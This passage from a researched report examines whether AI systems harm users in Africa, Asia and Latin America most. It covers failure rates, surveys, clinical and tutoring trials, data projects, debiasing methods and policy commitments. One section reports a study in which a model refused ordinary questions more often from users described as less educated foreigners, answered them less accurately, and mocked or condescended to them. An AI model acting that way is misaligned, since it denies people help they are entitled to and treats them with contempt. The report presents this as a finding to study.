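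## Whether users in underrepresented regions are harmed most

Many of the systems described so far work worse for people in Africa, Asia or Latin America than for people in rich Western countries, but this does not show that people in those regions are harmed most. A system may fail mainly on trivial questions, have few users there, or still be better than what they had before.

The claim has four parts: how often a system fails a user, how serious the failure is, how many people the system reaches, and what alternatives or redress they have. A simple formula combines three of these:

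uncorrected failures = number of uses × share of uses that fail × share of failures that nobody corrects

People who say that users in the Global South are harmed most usually have in mind the risk per use rather than the total number of failures. Suppose people in a rich country use a chatbot 100 million times a year, it fails 5% of the time, and they catch 90% of the failures. In a poor country, people use it 5 million times, it fails 15% of the time, and they catch 60%. The rich country has more uncaught failures (500,000 against 300,000), but each use in the poor country is 12 times as likely to end in one (6% against 0.5%). Comparing harm also requires knowing the average damage a failure does, which is much harder to measure.

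### How often systems fail

Researchers have measured failure rates far better than they have the other three parts. These rates can differ greatly between countries, as they did between Nigeria and the United States in *NaijaFacts*.

The gap is smaller for everyday manners. When Eriksson and colleagues compared models' ratings of behaviour with people's own, the average error was about a fifth larger for African societies than for Western ones. The errors were 0.99 and 0.81 for GPT-5, 0.78 and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.94 and 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude's error for African societies was slightly smaller than GPT-5's for Western ones, so a user's choice of model may matter as much as where she lives. This comparison is rough because the models' settings differed.

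Models can also fail by not answering. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) reports that one model, when asked for national statistics about AI, gave a number in only 11.4% of its answers. It refused or reported having no data more often for poorer countries. A user in Angola who gets no figure goes without the information but can see that the model has failed, so this is less dangerous than the confident wrong figures that Hung found in other models.

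Not every gap runs between North and South, since face recognition also makes many false matches among South Korean and Japanese men.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

A model may also give a worse answer because of what it has been told about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short description of a user before each of 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. In one experiment, they described more and less educated American and Iranian users with the same hobbies. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

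| Model | No description | Educated American | Less educated American | Educated Iranian | Less educated Iranian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

In this experiment, describing the user as Iranian hardly changed Claude's accuracy if she was educated, but lowered it by 22 points if she was not. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with any of the user descriptions. Llama's accuracy fell with all of them, and was lower for the educated American than for the educated Iranian.

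Results varied somewhat with other user descriptions. When the descriptions were based on real PhD students, Claude answered 91% to 93% of the science questions correctly for Iranians and 95% for Americans. With another set of descriptions of less educated users, including Americans, GPT-4 scored 2 to 3 points lower on the science questions. In a further experiment, all three models did significantly worse on the misconception questions when the user was less educated. The problem affected every model tested, but to very different degrees.

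Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. It declined to tell one such user on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, but answered everyone else correctly. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in fewer than 1% of those to highly educated users.

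The user descriptions were partly caricatures. One was of Alexei, who comes from a "small village in Russia" and fixes old cars. Real users rarely introduce themselves like this before asking a question. But chatbots that remember earlier conversations can build up a similar description over time, which is why Poole-Dayan and colleagues found the result concerning.

All three models are now obsolete, but newer studies have tested related questions on open models. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two small models responded differently to users who stated their identity than to users who only wrote in a dialect, so results from one kind of test may not apply to the other.

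*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested how the fluency of a request affects the answers of 34 open models. It used real Chinese requests for help with writing, which a model translated into English of varying quality. Another model rated the answers on a five-point scale. Each step up a four-level scale for an aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or spelling and punctuation, raised the rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. If the steps are equal, going from the worst to the best English on one of these scales raises the rating by about half to twice as much as using a model ten times the size.

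The models rarely copied users' spelling mistakes, but their answers to thin or badly organised requests tended to be thin or badly organised too. That is a disadvantage for someone who uses a chatbot because she finds it hard to write a formal letter in English. Part of the effect may have little to do with English, though. One of the scales measures how well a request develops its ideas, and a request that leaves out information will get a worse answer in any language. The ratings are also rough, with a correlation of 0.55 between the model's scores and people's. In addition, all the badly written requests were translations from Chinese.

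### The work of making AI usable

Test scores do not show what users do about bad answers. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) defines its title term as the extra work people have to do when an AI system does not suit their language, culture, internet connection or way of working. The researchers surveyed AI users through social media and professional networks, and kept 282 responses from Kenya and 129 from Nigeria after removing duplicates and suspected fraud. Respondents ticked the problems they had with AI tools, and the researchers sorted these problems into four types.

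| Type of problem | Examples | Share of respondents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language and culture | Misunderstands my accent or language, lacks cultural awareness | 51.9 |
| Infrastructure | Needs a stronger internet signal, takes too long to load | 43.1 |
| Reliability | Gives wrong answers, doesn't list its sources | 33.8 |
| Interaction | I struggle with prompting | 14.0 |

These are shares of the 385 people who ticked at least one problem on the researchers' list. Among all 411 respondents, the first figure would be 48.7%. The paper also reports that every person it could score had at least one kind of problem, but this follows from leaving out the people who ticked none.

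Infrastructure problems were more common in Kenya (47.0%) than in Nigeria (33.9%). Even perfect training data would not fix them, so a large part of the burden in this survey has other causes.

Only 9.2% of respondents ticked "Gives wrong answers" and 8.8% ticked misinformation. These figures are surprisingly low given how badly models do on questions about Nigeria. Perhaps these users mostly ask for help with essays or code, where the models do well. Or they may not notice many of the errors, in which case a survey will miss the most harmful ones.

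About 85% of respondents checked answers against another source, most often Google. People with reliability problems were more likely to check than others (91.5% versus 80.8%). Those with infrastructure problems were somewhat less likely to check than others (80.7% versus 87.2%). This last difference could be due to chance, but it makes sense because checking an answer online also takes a working connection.

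The respondents were a privileged group. About 95% were under 35, and 85% had been to college or university. Oyemike and colleagues plausibly infer that other Kenyans and Nigerians probably have a harder time. A bigger limitation is the lack of a comparison group outside Africa. Americans also check answers and reword their prompts, so the survey cannot show that Kenyans do more of this work than Americans.

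### Who comes into contact with AI

Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) point out in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that people without internet access produce less of the online data that models learn from. The people whom chatbots would serve worst may therefore be among those who use them least. This would reduce the total harm from misleading answers, but these people would also miss the benefits of chatbots.

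Access varies widely within the Global South. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) cites figures of about 80% of Peruvians and 90% of Argentines online. Many people in both countries can therefore try a health chatbot, but a speaker of one of Peru's 48 Indigenous languages may get much less from it than a Spanish speaker in Lima. Access also depends on money, and only 27% of the respondents in Kenya and Nigeria used a paid version of an AI tool. The gaps between English and African languages are largest in small, cheap models, so people who cannot pay may encounter these gaps more often.

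Government software can reverse this pattern. The families who lost their ration cards through Samagra Vedika had not chosen to use AI. The system checked them because they were poor enough to need subsidised food, and a count of chatbot users would miss them. Poor people may thus be checked often by AI systems while having little contact with the ones that could help them.

### How serious the failures are, and who can get them put right

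Most tests count every error equally, so a chatbot loses as many points for getting the date of a battle wrong as for getting the dose of a medicine wrong. The same error can also harm some people much more than others. Being wrongly refused a $50 loan is a nuisance to someone with savings, but a farmer who needed the money for seed may lose a season's income. Such differences in circumstances are a good reason to expect failures to hurt poor people more, but they are not a measurement of that harm.

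Redress is also harder to measure than to describe. Anthony and colleagues write that technology companies often keep their policy and responsible-AI teams at their US headquarters, while regional offices handle sales and local operations. Someone in Nairobi who complains about a harmful system may reach a helpful employee who can't change it. Governments may hesitate to press the company because they want its investment.

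Two cases fit this account. The maker of the American hospital program corrected its bias, while Facebook was slow to hire moderators for Myanmar. But somebody chose to investigate these cases, and American patients did not know about the program's bias until researchers obtained its data.

Distrust of AI is a poor measure of harm. Anthony and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which people in lower-income countries distrusted AI most, but their distrust might come from bad experiences with AI or from having little experience with it.

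### Why incident databases cannot settle the matter

Incident databases collect cases, largely from news reports, in which an AI system harmed somebody or nearly did. Counting the entries for each country is an unreliable way to test whether users in underrepresented regions are harmed most, because a case is recorded only if the victim realises that software was involved and tells somebody who will publish the story, and an editor of the database then finds the report and can read it. Families in Telangana often had no way to know that software was involved, because the state cancelled their cards without notice.

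Losses at each step multiply. If country A has 1,000 incidents and half of them pass each of the three steps, the database will contain 125 of them. If country B has 5,000 incidents but only a fifth pass each step, the database will contain 40. Country B would appear to have about a third as many incidents as country A when it actually has five times as many. Readers could not detect this from the entries alone, because the entries contain no information about the cases that were lost.

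Statisticians sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two independent lists. If one list has 60 incidents, another has 40 and 8 appear on both, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 8 = 300. This works only if appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other. Two databases that both rely on English-language news will tend to include and miss the same cases, so the estimate will be too low. The error will probably be largest for countries whose news is mostly in other languages.

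More entries in an incident database can be a sign of better scrutiny. India may have many recorded cases partly because its journalists investigate welfare software and its courts hear complaints. A database can prove that a certain kind of harm occurs, but its totals depend as much on reporting as on the amount of harm.

### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

A system can be less accurate for one group and still help that group more. Suppose a medical chatbot is right 90% of the time in a country where doctors are right 95% of the time, and 75% of the time in a country where the available advice is right only 60% of the time. Relying on the chatbot instead would make people in the first country worse off and people in the second better off. Access to doctors does vary widely between regions. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the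 OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial published in 2026 by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues.

The trial took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treat most of its patients. A tool called AI Consult reads their notes as they type and warns them of possible mistakes. It uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with instructions about Kenyan treatment guidelines. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer says she would have sent home an infant with a heart defect if she hadn't had the tool.

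An earlier study by Penda and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits and gave the tool to about half the clinicians. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits from the written records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures imply that those without it made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, so there was a lot to improve. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of the patients in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

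The randomised trial found much the same. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. But the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the tool, and at another only 90 of 675 did. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may not have prevented any failures.

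A panel of experts did rate the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often. The tool may have improved what clinicians wrote more than what they did, which would explain why the patients' results differed from these ratings. Another possible explanation is that most patients recover anyway, which leaves few failures to prevent. Clinicians also ignored much of the tool's good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. But clinicians fully followed only 19.5%, and the panel thought their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

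About 4% of those warnings contained advice that was at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The investigators traced none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The model cost about 4 cents a patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

This is good evidence against the idea that a model trained mostly on data from rich countries must do more harm than good in Kenya. It does not extend to patients who ask a chatbot at home, because at Penda a trained person made every decision and the tool had been adapted over months. Penda's clinics are also better than most. According to Korom and colleagues, an earlier rule-based system without AI, together with other improvements, had raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. For a clinic with neither system, the more important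 comparison may be between the AI tool and the cheaper rule-based one.

### Tutoring in Benin City

In the World Bank study *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot as an English tutor in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. They randomly assigned 657 interested students to the program and 671 to a control group. In June and July 2024, students in the program worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, in up to twelve 90-minute sessions after school. Teachers supervised them and supplied the opening prompts.

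The winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test and 0.24 higher on its English part. A gain of 0.24 would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The winners also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's ordinary English exam. De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with one and a half to two years of normal schooling, a figure that depends as much on how little students usually learn in a year as on the tutor's effect.

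Two features of the study could have exaggerated the effect. The control group got no extra lessons, so the result combines the effects of the chatbot and up to 18 hours of supervised English practice. A teacher with a textbook might have achieved part of the same gain. Also, only 64% of the winners and 50% of the control group took the final test. If weaker winners were more likely to miss it than weaker control students, the winners' average would look too high. The researchers adjusted for earlier exam results, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. However, some control students got into the sessions, which would make the effect look smaller.

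The tutor helped students at every level, but it helped those from better-off homes more. For many of the poorest students, the trial was one of their first experiences with a computer. A chatbot can therefore help nearly everyone in a class and still widen the gap between richer and poorer students. Because the tutor taught English, the language that models handle best, the trial shows little about how well a chatbot would teach mathematics in Edo, a language spoken in the region.

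De Simone and colleagues cite two other trials with mixed results. In Ghana, students who spent an hour a week with an AI mathematics tutor on a phone improved by 0.36 standard deviations more than others. In Türkiye, students who relied too heavily on a chatbot learned less, but students did better with a version whose instructions protected learning. Whether a chatbot helps or harms students may therefore depend on how schools use it.

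### Income, education and place

Even a large difference in failure rates between two countries may have little to do with the countries themselves. Suppose a chatbot fails 5% of the time for people who write fluent English on a good connection, and 20% of the time for everyone else, wherever they live. If 90% of users in a rich country and 20% in a poor one belong to the first group, the average failure rates will be 6.5% and 17%. Users in the poor country would fare worse even though the chatbot doesn't treat anyone differently because of where they are. Their higher failure rate would still matter for deciding who needs help, but choosing the right help also depends on the cause, since a better connection might do more for these users than adding text about their country to the training data.

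The results for Claude 3 Opus show that an average can hide large differences between users from the same country. In one experiment, accuracy was almost the same for an educated Iranian as for an educated American, but much lower for a less educated Iranian. Even the Iranians described as PhD students lost only a few points, so a study that recruited Iranian engineers would probably have found a much smaller problem. Studies of the Global South often reach mainly such people, as the Kenyan and Nigerian survey did.

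Disadvantaged people in rich countries can also get poor answers from AI, and because of how they write, some may get worse answers than educated people in the Global South. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote questions in the style of many imagined people. Of the 14 whose style led to the worst results, 9 had not finished high school and 4 were elderly, and some of their descriptions mentioned rural or isolated places.

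Anthony and colleagues likewise argue that many AI harms are not unique to any region, because they come from inequality and from who has the power to call attention to harm and get redress. The same harms therefore occur among marginalised communities in Europe and North America, such as the Black patients whom the American hospital program passed over.

Geography still matters. The best models answer questions about Nigeria's official statistics far less accurately than questions about America's, no matter who asks, and there is strong evidence that models' knowledge of places is worst for underrepresented regions. But the people most at risk of harm overall are probably those with several disadvantages at once, such as a poor woman who speaks a language with few speakers and depends on a benefit that software can stop. Such people are more common in poor countries, but an average for the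 Global South obscures the harm to them because it also includes millions of students and office workers whom the same technology may already be helping.

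## What repairs have been tried and how far they work

Many recent projects collect data, which addresses representation bias but not other faults. More recordings of Kiswahili may improve a speech recogniser, for example, but they would not help a family in Telangana whose ration card the state cancelled because software confused two men with similar names. The projects announce targets more often than results, so it is hard to tell how much they have helped.

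### Collecting text and speech

Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, is one of the best-known collectors of language data. A Gates Foundation grant record, *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025), lists $4,998,785 over 40 months for language models and tools meant to help 1 billion people who mainly speak African languages, or about half a cent per person.

Masakhane's African Languages Hub also launched LINGUA Africa with Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org. According to Microsoft, its 26 projects cover more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages, with more than 500 million users in 47 countries. Africa has about 2,000 languages, so the projects still leave out most of them. AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, builds data and models for Indian languages.

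Google is funding Project Vaani, one of the largest speech collections. The project aims to record more than 150,000 hours across every district in India, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). India has nearly 800 districts, so each would supply a little under 200 hours on average. Covering every district matters because a recogniser trained on Hindi from Delhi may misunderstand a farmer in rural Rajasthan. The target is only about a seventh of the nearly one million hours that YouTube alone supplied to the speech datasets Longpre and colleagues audited.

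Common Crawl's approach is cheaper. It asks native speakers to suggest websites in their languages for its crawler to visit, and to check its language labels. These efforts can help only with pages that already exist. The share of pages with African web addresses, a crude measure, has barely changed since 2024, so there is little sign of a large effect so far.

Smaller projects that tested a model before and after adding new data give better evidence that collecting data works. Ramaswamy and colleagues spent about $67,000 gathering pictures in six regions, and adding them to the training data raised accuracy on similar pictures by 20.9%. A small model trained on a few thousand labelled tweets per language detected hate speech in African languages better on average than GPT-4o. In both cases the researchers collected examples for one task. A general collection of Hausa text might help less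 with any given task but would be useful for more of them.

Collecting data separately for each task can duplicate work. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, points out that organisations often collect language data for a single service and keep it to themselves. Even when they share it, they have usually not checked it well enough for others to use. Two health charities in Malawi could therefore both pay to record the same words.

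### The coalition of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, a group convened by the Gates Foundation promised to coordinate such work. The foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 signatories, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Masakhane, AI4Bharat, the World Bank and a Senegalese ministry. They aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer signed, although they make many of the models that anyone can download.

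The group plans to build shared data under open licences, measure progress, turn the data into working tools, and protect people's privacy and consent. But its founding text, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, doesn't name the languages, set a budget or define how well a tool must work. It says only that AI should work well enough for speakers "to accomplish what matters to them".

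Whether the coalition succeeds could depend on the missing definition. Claude Fable 5.2 keeps 98.5% of its English score on an exam translated into Yoruba, so by that measure Yoruba speakers already have what the coalition promises. But the eight models in *NaijaFacts* averaged 11% on questions about Nigeria asked in Yoruba, and by that measure Yoruba speakers are far from having it. The result would also depend on whether the coalition tested the best paid model or the free one that most people use.

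Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, Elizabeth Kelly, told the Associated Press that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". The coalition has not decided how it will govern itself, ABC News reports, but a secretariat will track each signatory's promises. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which signed the commitment, is calling on the other signatories to follow through, including by testing their systems in low-resource languages.

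The founding text also acknowledges that people need electricity, an internet connection and cheap devices. Without these, a good Hausa chatbot would be of little use to many Hausa speakers, but the coalition's four areas of work do not include these needs.

### Consent, licences and control

The Mozilla Data Collective lets communities share datasets on terms they choose. Most people whose writing ends up in a web crawl never agreed to have it used to train AI. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the collective, told the Associated Press that reliance on scraped data is the "original sin" of many AI tools.

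Even when every speaker consents to being recorded, someone must still decide who may use the recordings. Suppose 300 people in a Kenyan village agree to record folk tales in Dholuo, and the collector publishes the recordings under an open licence, which lets anyone use them. A Kenyan company can then use them to build a telephone health service without paying for data. An American company can also use them to build a rival service and charge Kenyans for it, and a fraudster can use them to learn to imitate Dholuo speakers. A licence that bans commercial use would rule out both companies, but the fraudster would probably ignore it.

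The village may also object to something each speaker accepted, such as publishing a story that only elders should tell. Advocates of community control want the group to have a say in who uses its data, and some want it to share in the profits. In its text, the coalition promises to protect "data sovereignty" and return value to communities, but also to make non-proprietary data open to every builder. It does not explain there which promise takes priority if a community wants to exclude someone.

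Consent is also hard to withdraw. A speaker who changes her mind can ask the collector to delete her recording, but that does not remove its influence from models already trained on it. Consent also means little when people depend on the institution asking for it. The families in Salta who answered questions about their daughters relied on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk.

### Training an existing model further

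Regional models such as SEA-LION, for Southeast Asia, and Latam-GPT, for Latin America, are meant to handle local languages and subjects better than general-purpose models do. Their developers can train a model from scratch or continue pretraining an existing one on local text. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) compares the two approaches.

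They began with TinyLlama, a small open model trained on 1 trillion tokens, nearly all English, and trained it further on about 120 billion tokens of Portuguese from three Common Crawl archives. For comparison, they used a version of TinyLlama that had instead read another trillion tokens of English, and models trained only on Portuguese. All of them took 14 tests in Portuguese. To make the tests comparable, the researchers converted each score with the formula

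100 × (score − score from guessing) / (highest possible score − score from guessing)

and averaged the results, so that 0 means no better than guessing.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens of English | 17.4 |
| 2 trillion tokens of English | 20.9 |
| 1 trillion of English, then 120 billion of Portuguese | 27.1 |
| 120 billion of Portuguese only | 11.7 |
| 120 billion of Portuguese only, read twice | 14.9 |

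The Portuguese text added 9.7 points and the extra trillion tokens of English added 3.5. Per token, Portuguese helped about 23 times as much. But the model trained only on Portuguese did worse than the one trained only on English, so much of what a model needs for these tests carries over from one language to the other. A country that wants its own model will probably get a better one for the same money by adapting an existing model than by training one from scratch.

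These were small models, and 27.1 is still a low score. Half of the 14 tests were translated from English and barely measure knowledge of Brazil, though others included Brazilian university entrance exams. Leading commercial models have already been trained on a lot of Portuguese, so adding more would probably help them less.

The method also needs far more text than most low-resource languages have. Portuguese made up an average of about 1.8% of the pages in the three archives. Kinyarwanda makes up about 0.003% of a recent crawl, a share roughly 600 times smaller. If Kinyarwanda pages were as long as Portuguese ones and survived cleaning at the same rate, three archives would yield about 200 million tokens. Temperature sampling would repeat those tokens more often during training, but could not make up for a shortage of that size.

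Adapting a model to a language also doesn't guarantee that it will learn about the country where the language is spoken, as *NaijaFacts* found with small models adapted to Nigerian languages. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) suggests building smaller models for groups of related languages instead of one model for every language. Fewer languages would then compete for each model's capacity, but this wouldn't help a language such as Basque, which has no known relatives.

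### Data made by other models

Developers can also use a strong model to produce training data that people have not written. An existing quality filter for educational web pages, trained only on English, did badly on Portuguese pages, with an F1 score of 0.48. Almeida and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 110,000 Portuguese pages and trained a new filter on those ratings. The new filter scored 0.77.

GPT-4o also rated the test pages, so the new filter's score measures how well the filter agrees with GPT-4o, not with Brazilian teachers. Adding the pages that scored highest for educational or scientific content to another Portuguese collection raised a language model's average test score by only up to about 1.5 points, and the model trained with these pages was behind for part of the training. The same method would probably work worse in a language that GPT-4o reads badly.

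Machine translation can supply much larger amounts of text. A developer might translate English textbooks into Yoruba to teach a model more Yoruba vocabulary and grammar. This addresses the language effect but does little about the knowledge effect, because a translated American textbook contains no more about Nigeria than the original. Machine-translated text may also teach the model stiff or wrong Yoruba.

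Translation errors can be dangerous even when every word has an equivalent. The Gates Foundation warned in a report that a model could translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her water has broken as "thrown away water". A medical chatbot trained on thousands of such translations would learn to miss the start of labour. Native speakers can check a sample, but the cost of checking everything would cancel much of the saving from machine translation.

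### Looking up facts instead of remembering them

A chatbot that has not learned Nigeria's birth rate can still give the right answer if it has access to the official report. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. When a new survey comes out, the developer can add it to the collection without retraining the model.

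Having a model search for information before it answers is well suited to official statistics, which are public but hard for models to recall. When asked in English, the strongest models in *NaijaFacts* answered no more than 29% of the questions about Nigeria correctly. In a hypothetical case where the search finds the right table 90% of the time and the model reads the right number from it 90% of the time, the model would answer 81% of the questions correctly. If the questions were in Yoruba and the search found the right English table only 60% of the time, accuracy would fall to 54%, even if the model read the tables just as well. Poor language support can therefore undermine the search as well as the answer.

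*NaijaFacts* would be a misleading test of this repair. Most of its answers about Nigeria come from one health survey, so a developer could supply them by adding a single PDF. A better test would draw on many reports, including badly scanned ones, and contain some questions with no published answer, to which a good system should reply that it found nothing.

Having a model look up documents helps only with facts that somebody has written down in a usable form. It helps less with questions such as how to behave at a funeral in Accra. If the documents are online, it also adds a search that may fail or take longer on a weak connection.

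### Reducing caste and religious stereotypes

Adding data can leave stereotypes intact, so some researchers try to correct a model's word choices as it generates text. *A Multi-level Bias Elimination through a Decoding Approach with Knowledge Augmentation* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, designed for India and named AMBEDKAR after B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit lawyer who led the drafting of India's constitution.

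The method uses two models and leaves the first unchanged. The first proposes several likely next words. The second, trained on 10,000 questions and answers about the constitution's articles on equality, calculates how likely each word is after the original text. It repeats the calculation after an altered text, in which, for example, "peaceful" replaces "violent". The program then picks the word whose probability changes least. If a word has probability *p* after the original and *p*′ after the altered text, and *m* is the average of the two, the measure of change is

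½ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ *p*′ log(*p*′/*m*)

Suppose "Muslim" has a probability of 30% after a sentence about a violent protest and 5% after one about a peaceful protest, while "local" has probabilities of 10% and 9%. The measure of the difference between the two probabilities is about 0.05 for "Muslim" and 0.0001 for "local", so the program writes "local", which has the lower value.

To test the method, the researchers hid the names of castes and religions in Indian news passages and had models fill them in. Their bias score is the percentage of hidden names that a model guesses correctly. With GPT-2 Large, an old OpenAI model, as the first model and a Llama model as the second, the score for passages about Muslims fell from 46.7% to 11.1%. Across pairs of unrelated models, the score fell by an average of 26.4 percentage points for religion and 15.1 for caste. On matching prompts, the scores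 fell by 52% in English and 41% in Hindi. The researchers attribute the smaller fall in Hindi to noise from translation.

The measured drawbacks were small. Generating text took 6.29% longer per token. In a test with GPT-4o, the bias score fell from 72.5 to 37.4, while a standard measure of overlap with human-written text fell only from 32.1 to 31.7. The researchers acknowledge that the method sometimes produces awkward phrasing. It also requires running a second model, which can be expensive for a company that pays for each use.

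A more serious problem is that the bias score counts only correct guesses. In the paper's example, a passage about a protest over job quotas originally named Dalits. A model that fills in "Dalit" gets a bias score of 100%, while one that fills in "Muslim" gets 0%. A model that filled in "Muslim" for every crime in the news would therefore look unbiased on every passage that was about someone else. Part of the improvement may come from the models becoming worse at guessing or writing more vaguely.

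Vagueness can also do harm. In another example, an election candidate whose group is hidden feels discriminated against. The unmodified model made the speaker a Dalit. With AMBEDKAR, the speaker became a teacher who remarks that personal identity can influence public engagement. This removed the stereotype, but also the mention of discrimination. A Dalit journalist who used such a system to edit a report on caste violence might find that it had removed her main point. A fairer test would count separately how often the method removes false associations and true statements.

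### Is better representation enough?

In *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that including more groups in the training data is not enough to remove bias when developers build and test a model in one society and then export it to another whose conditions played no real part in its development. They are mainly concerned with health, which depends on biology, lifestyle and environment interacting over time.

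A developer might add 100,000 Peruvian patients to an American dataset but record only their age, sex and blood tests. The model would still lack information about altitude, diet, smoke from cooking fires and the distance to a clinic. It could predict worse outcomes for Peruvians with a certain blood test result without accounting for the cause, and its predictions might fail once the patients' circumstances changed.

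Other cases support part of this argument. Obermeyer and colleagues greatly reduced the bias of the American hospital program by using a better label, without adding patients to the data. Families in Telangana needed notice and a working appeals process more than a larger database.

But nobody can tell whether any other repair has worked for a group without data about that group, such as the American hospital's records of patients' race. A clinic in Lima that receives an imported program needs records of local patients to find out whether the program works there, even if the repair is to change the label or stop using the program.

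The two positions conflict less when training data and test data are considered separately. Training a model may take millions of records, but a few hundred well-chosen ones can reveal a large difference in error rates. So a country with a small budget might do better to pay for a good local test first and use the results to decide whether it needs more training data.

### European law and the New Delhi pledges

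Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, welfare and policing, to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also take into account the place and setting where people will use the system. The Act allows them, under strict conditions, to process sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which addresses one obstacle that auditors of caste bias face in India.

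The EU AI Act covers systems sold or used in the European Union, and systems elsewhere whose output people use there. It would therefore help a Kenyan who applies for a loan in Germany, but not one who applies in Nairobi to a lender that operates only in Kenya. A company could test a medical program on European patients to comply with the Act, then sell it in Kenya without testing it there. Article 10, which sets the Act's data requirements, also does not apply to a general chatbot unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.

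Europeans will also have to wait for this protection. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, announced at a summit in India on 19 February 2026, have a wider reach but are not binding. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

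*What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) says the companies promised to publish anonymous statistics about how people use their systems, and to work together to test AI in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. The promise to publish statistics is mainly about jobs and skills, but it could also help show who is harmed most. Nobody can estimate the number of harmful answers in Nigeria without knowing how many questions Nigerians ask. The statistics would help with this only if they included figures for each country and language.

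Bhatia and colleagues, who work at civil society and academic organisations, call the commitments an essential first step. They warn that translating an English test is not enough. Tuberculosis is common in India but rare in much of the West, so a translated American health test may leave out what Indian patients most need to ask. They want independent researchers to test the models, and companies to publish the results of their own tests and report back to the communities that helped. Even then, a test only finds faults, and a company could publish poor results in Oromo without improving its model.

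### What a useful test would report

Disaggregated evaluation reports results for each group separately instead of as one average. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, mainly concerns weapons and cyberattacks, but its advice on reporting applies more widely. It recommends reporting separate results for each language, type of harm and testing method, and for each dialect or script where relevant. It also recommends reporting how often the human raters disagreed.

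A single safety score may hide disagreement among raters. If raters in Kano split evenly on whether each answer is insulting, the model gets the same 50% score as if they had all agreed that half its answers were insulting. The first case calls for discussing the standard with local people, and the second for changing the model.

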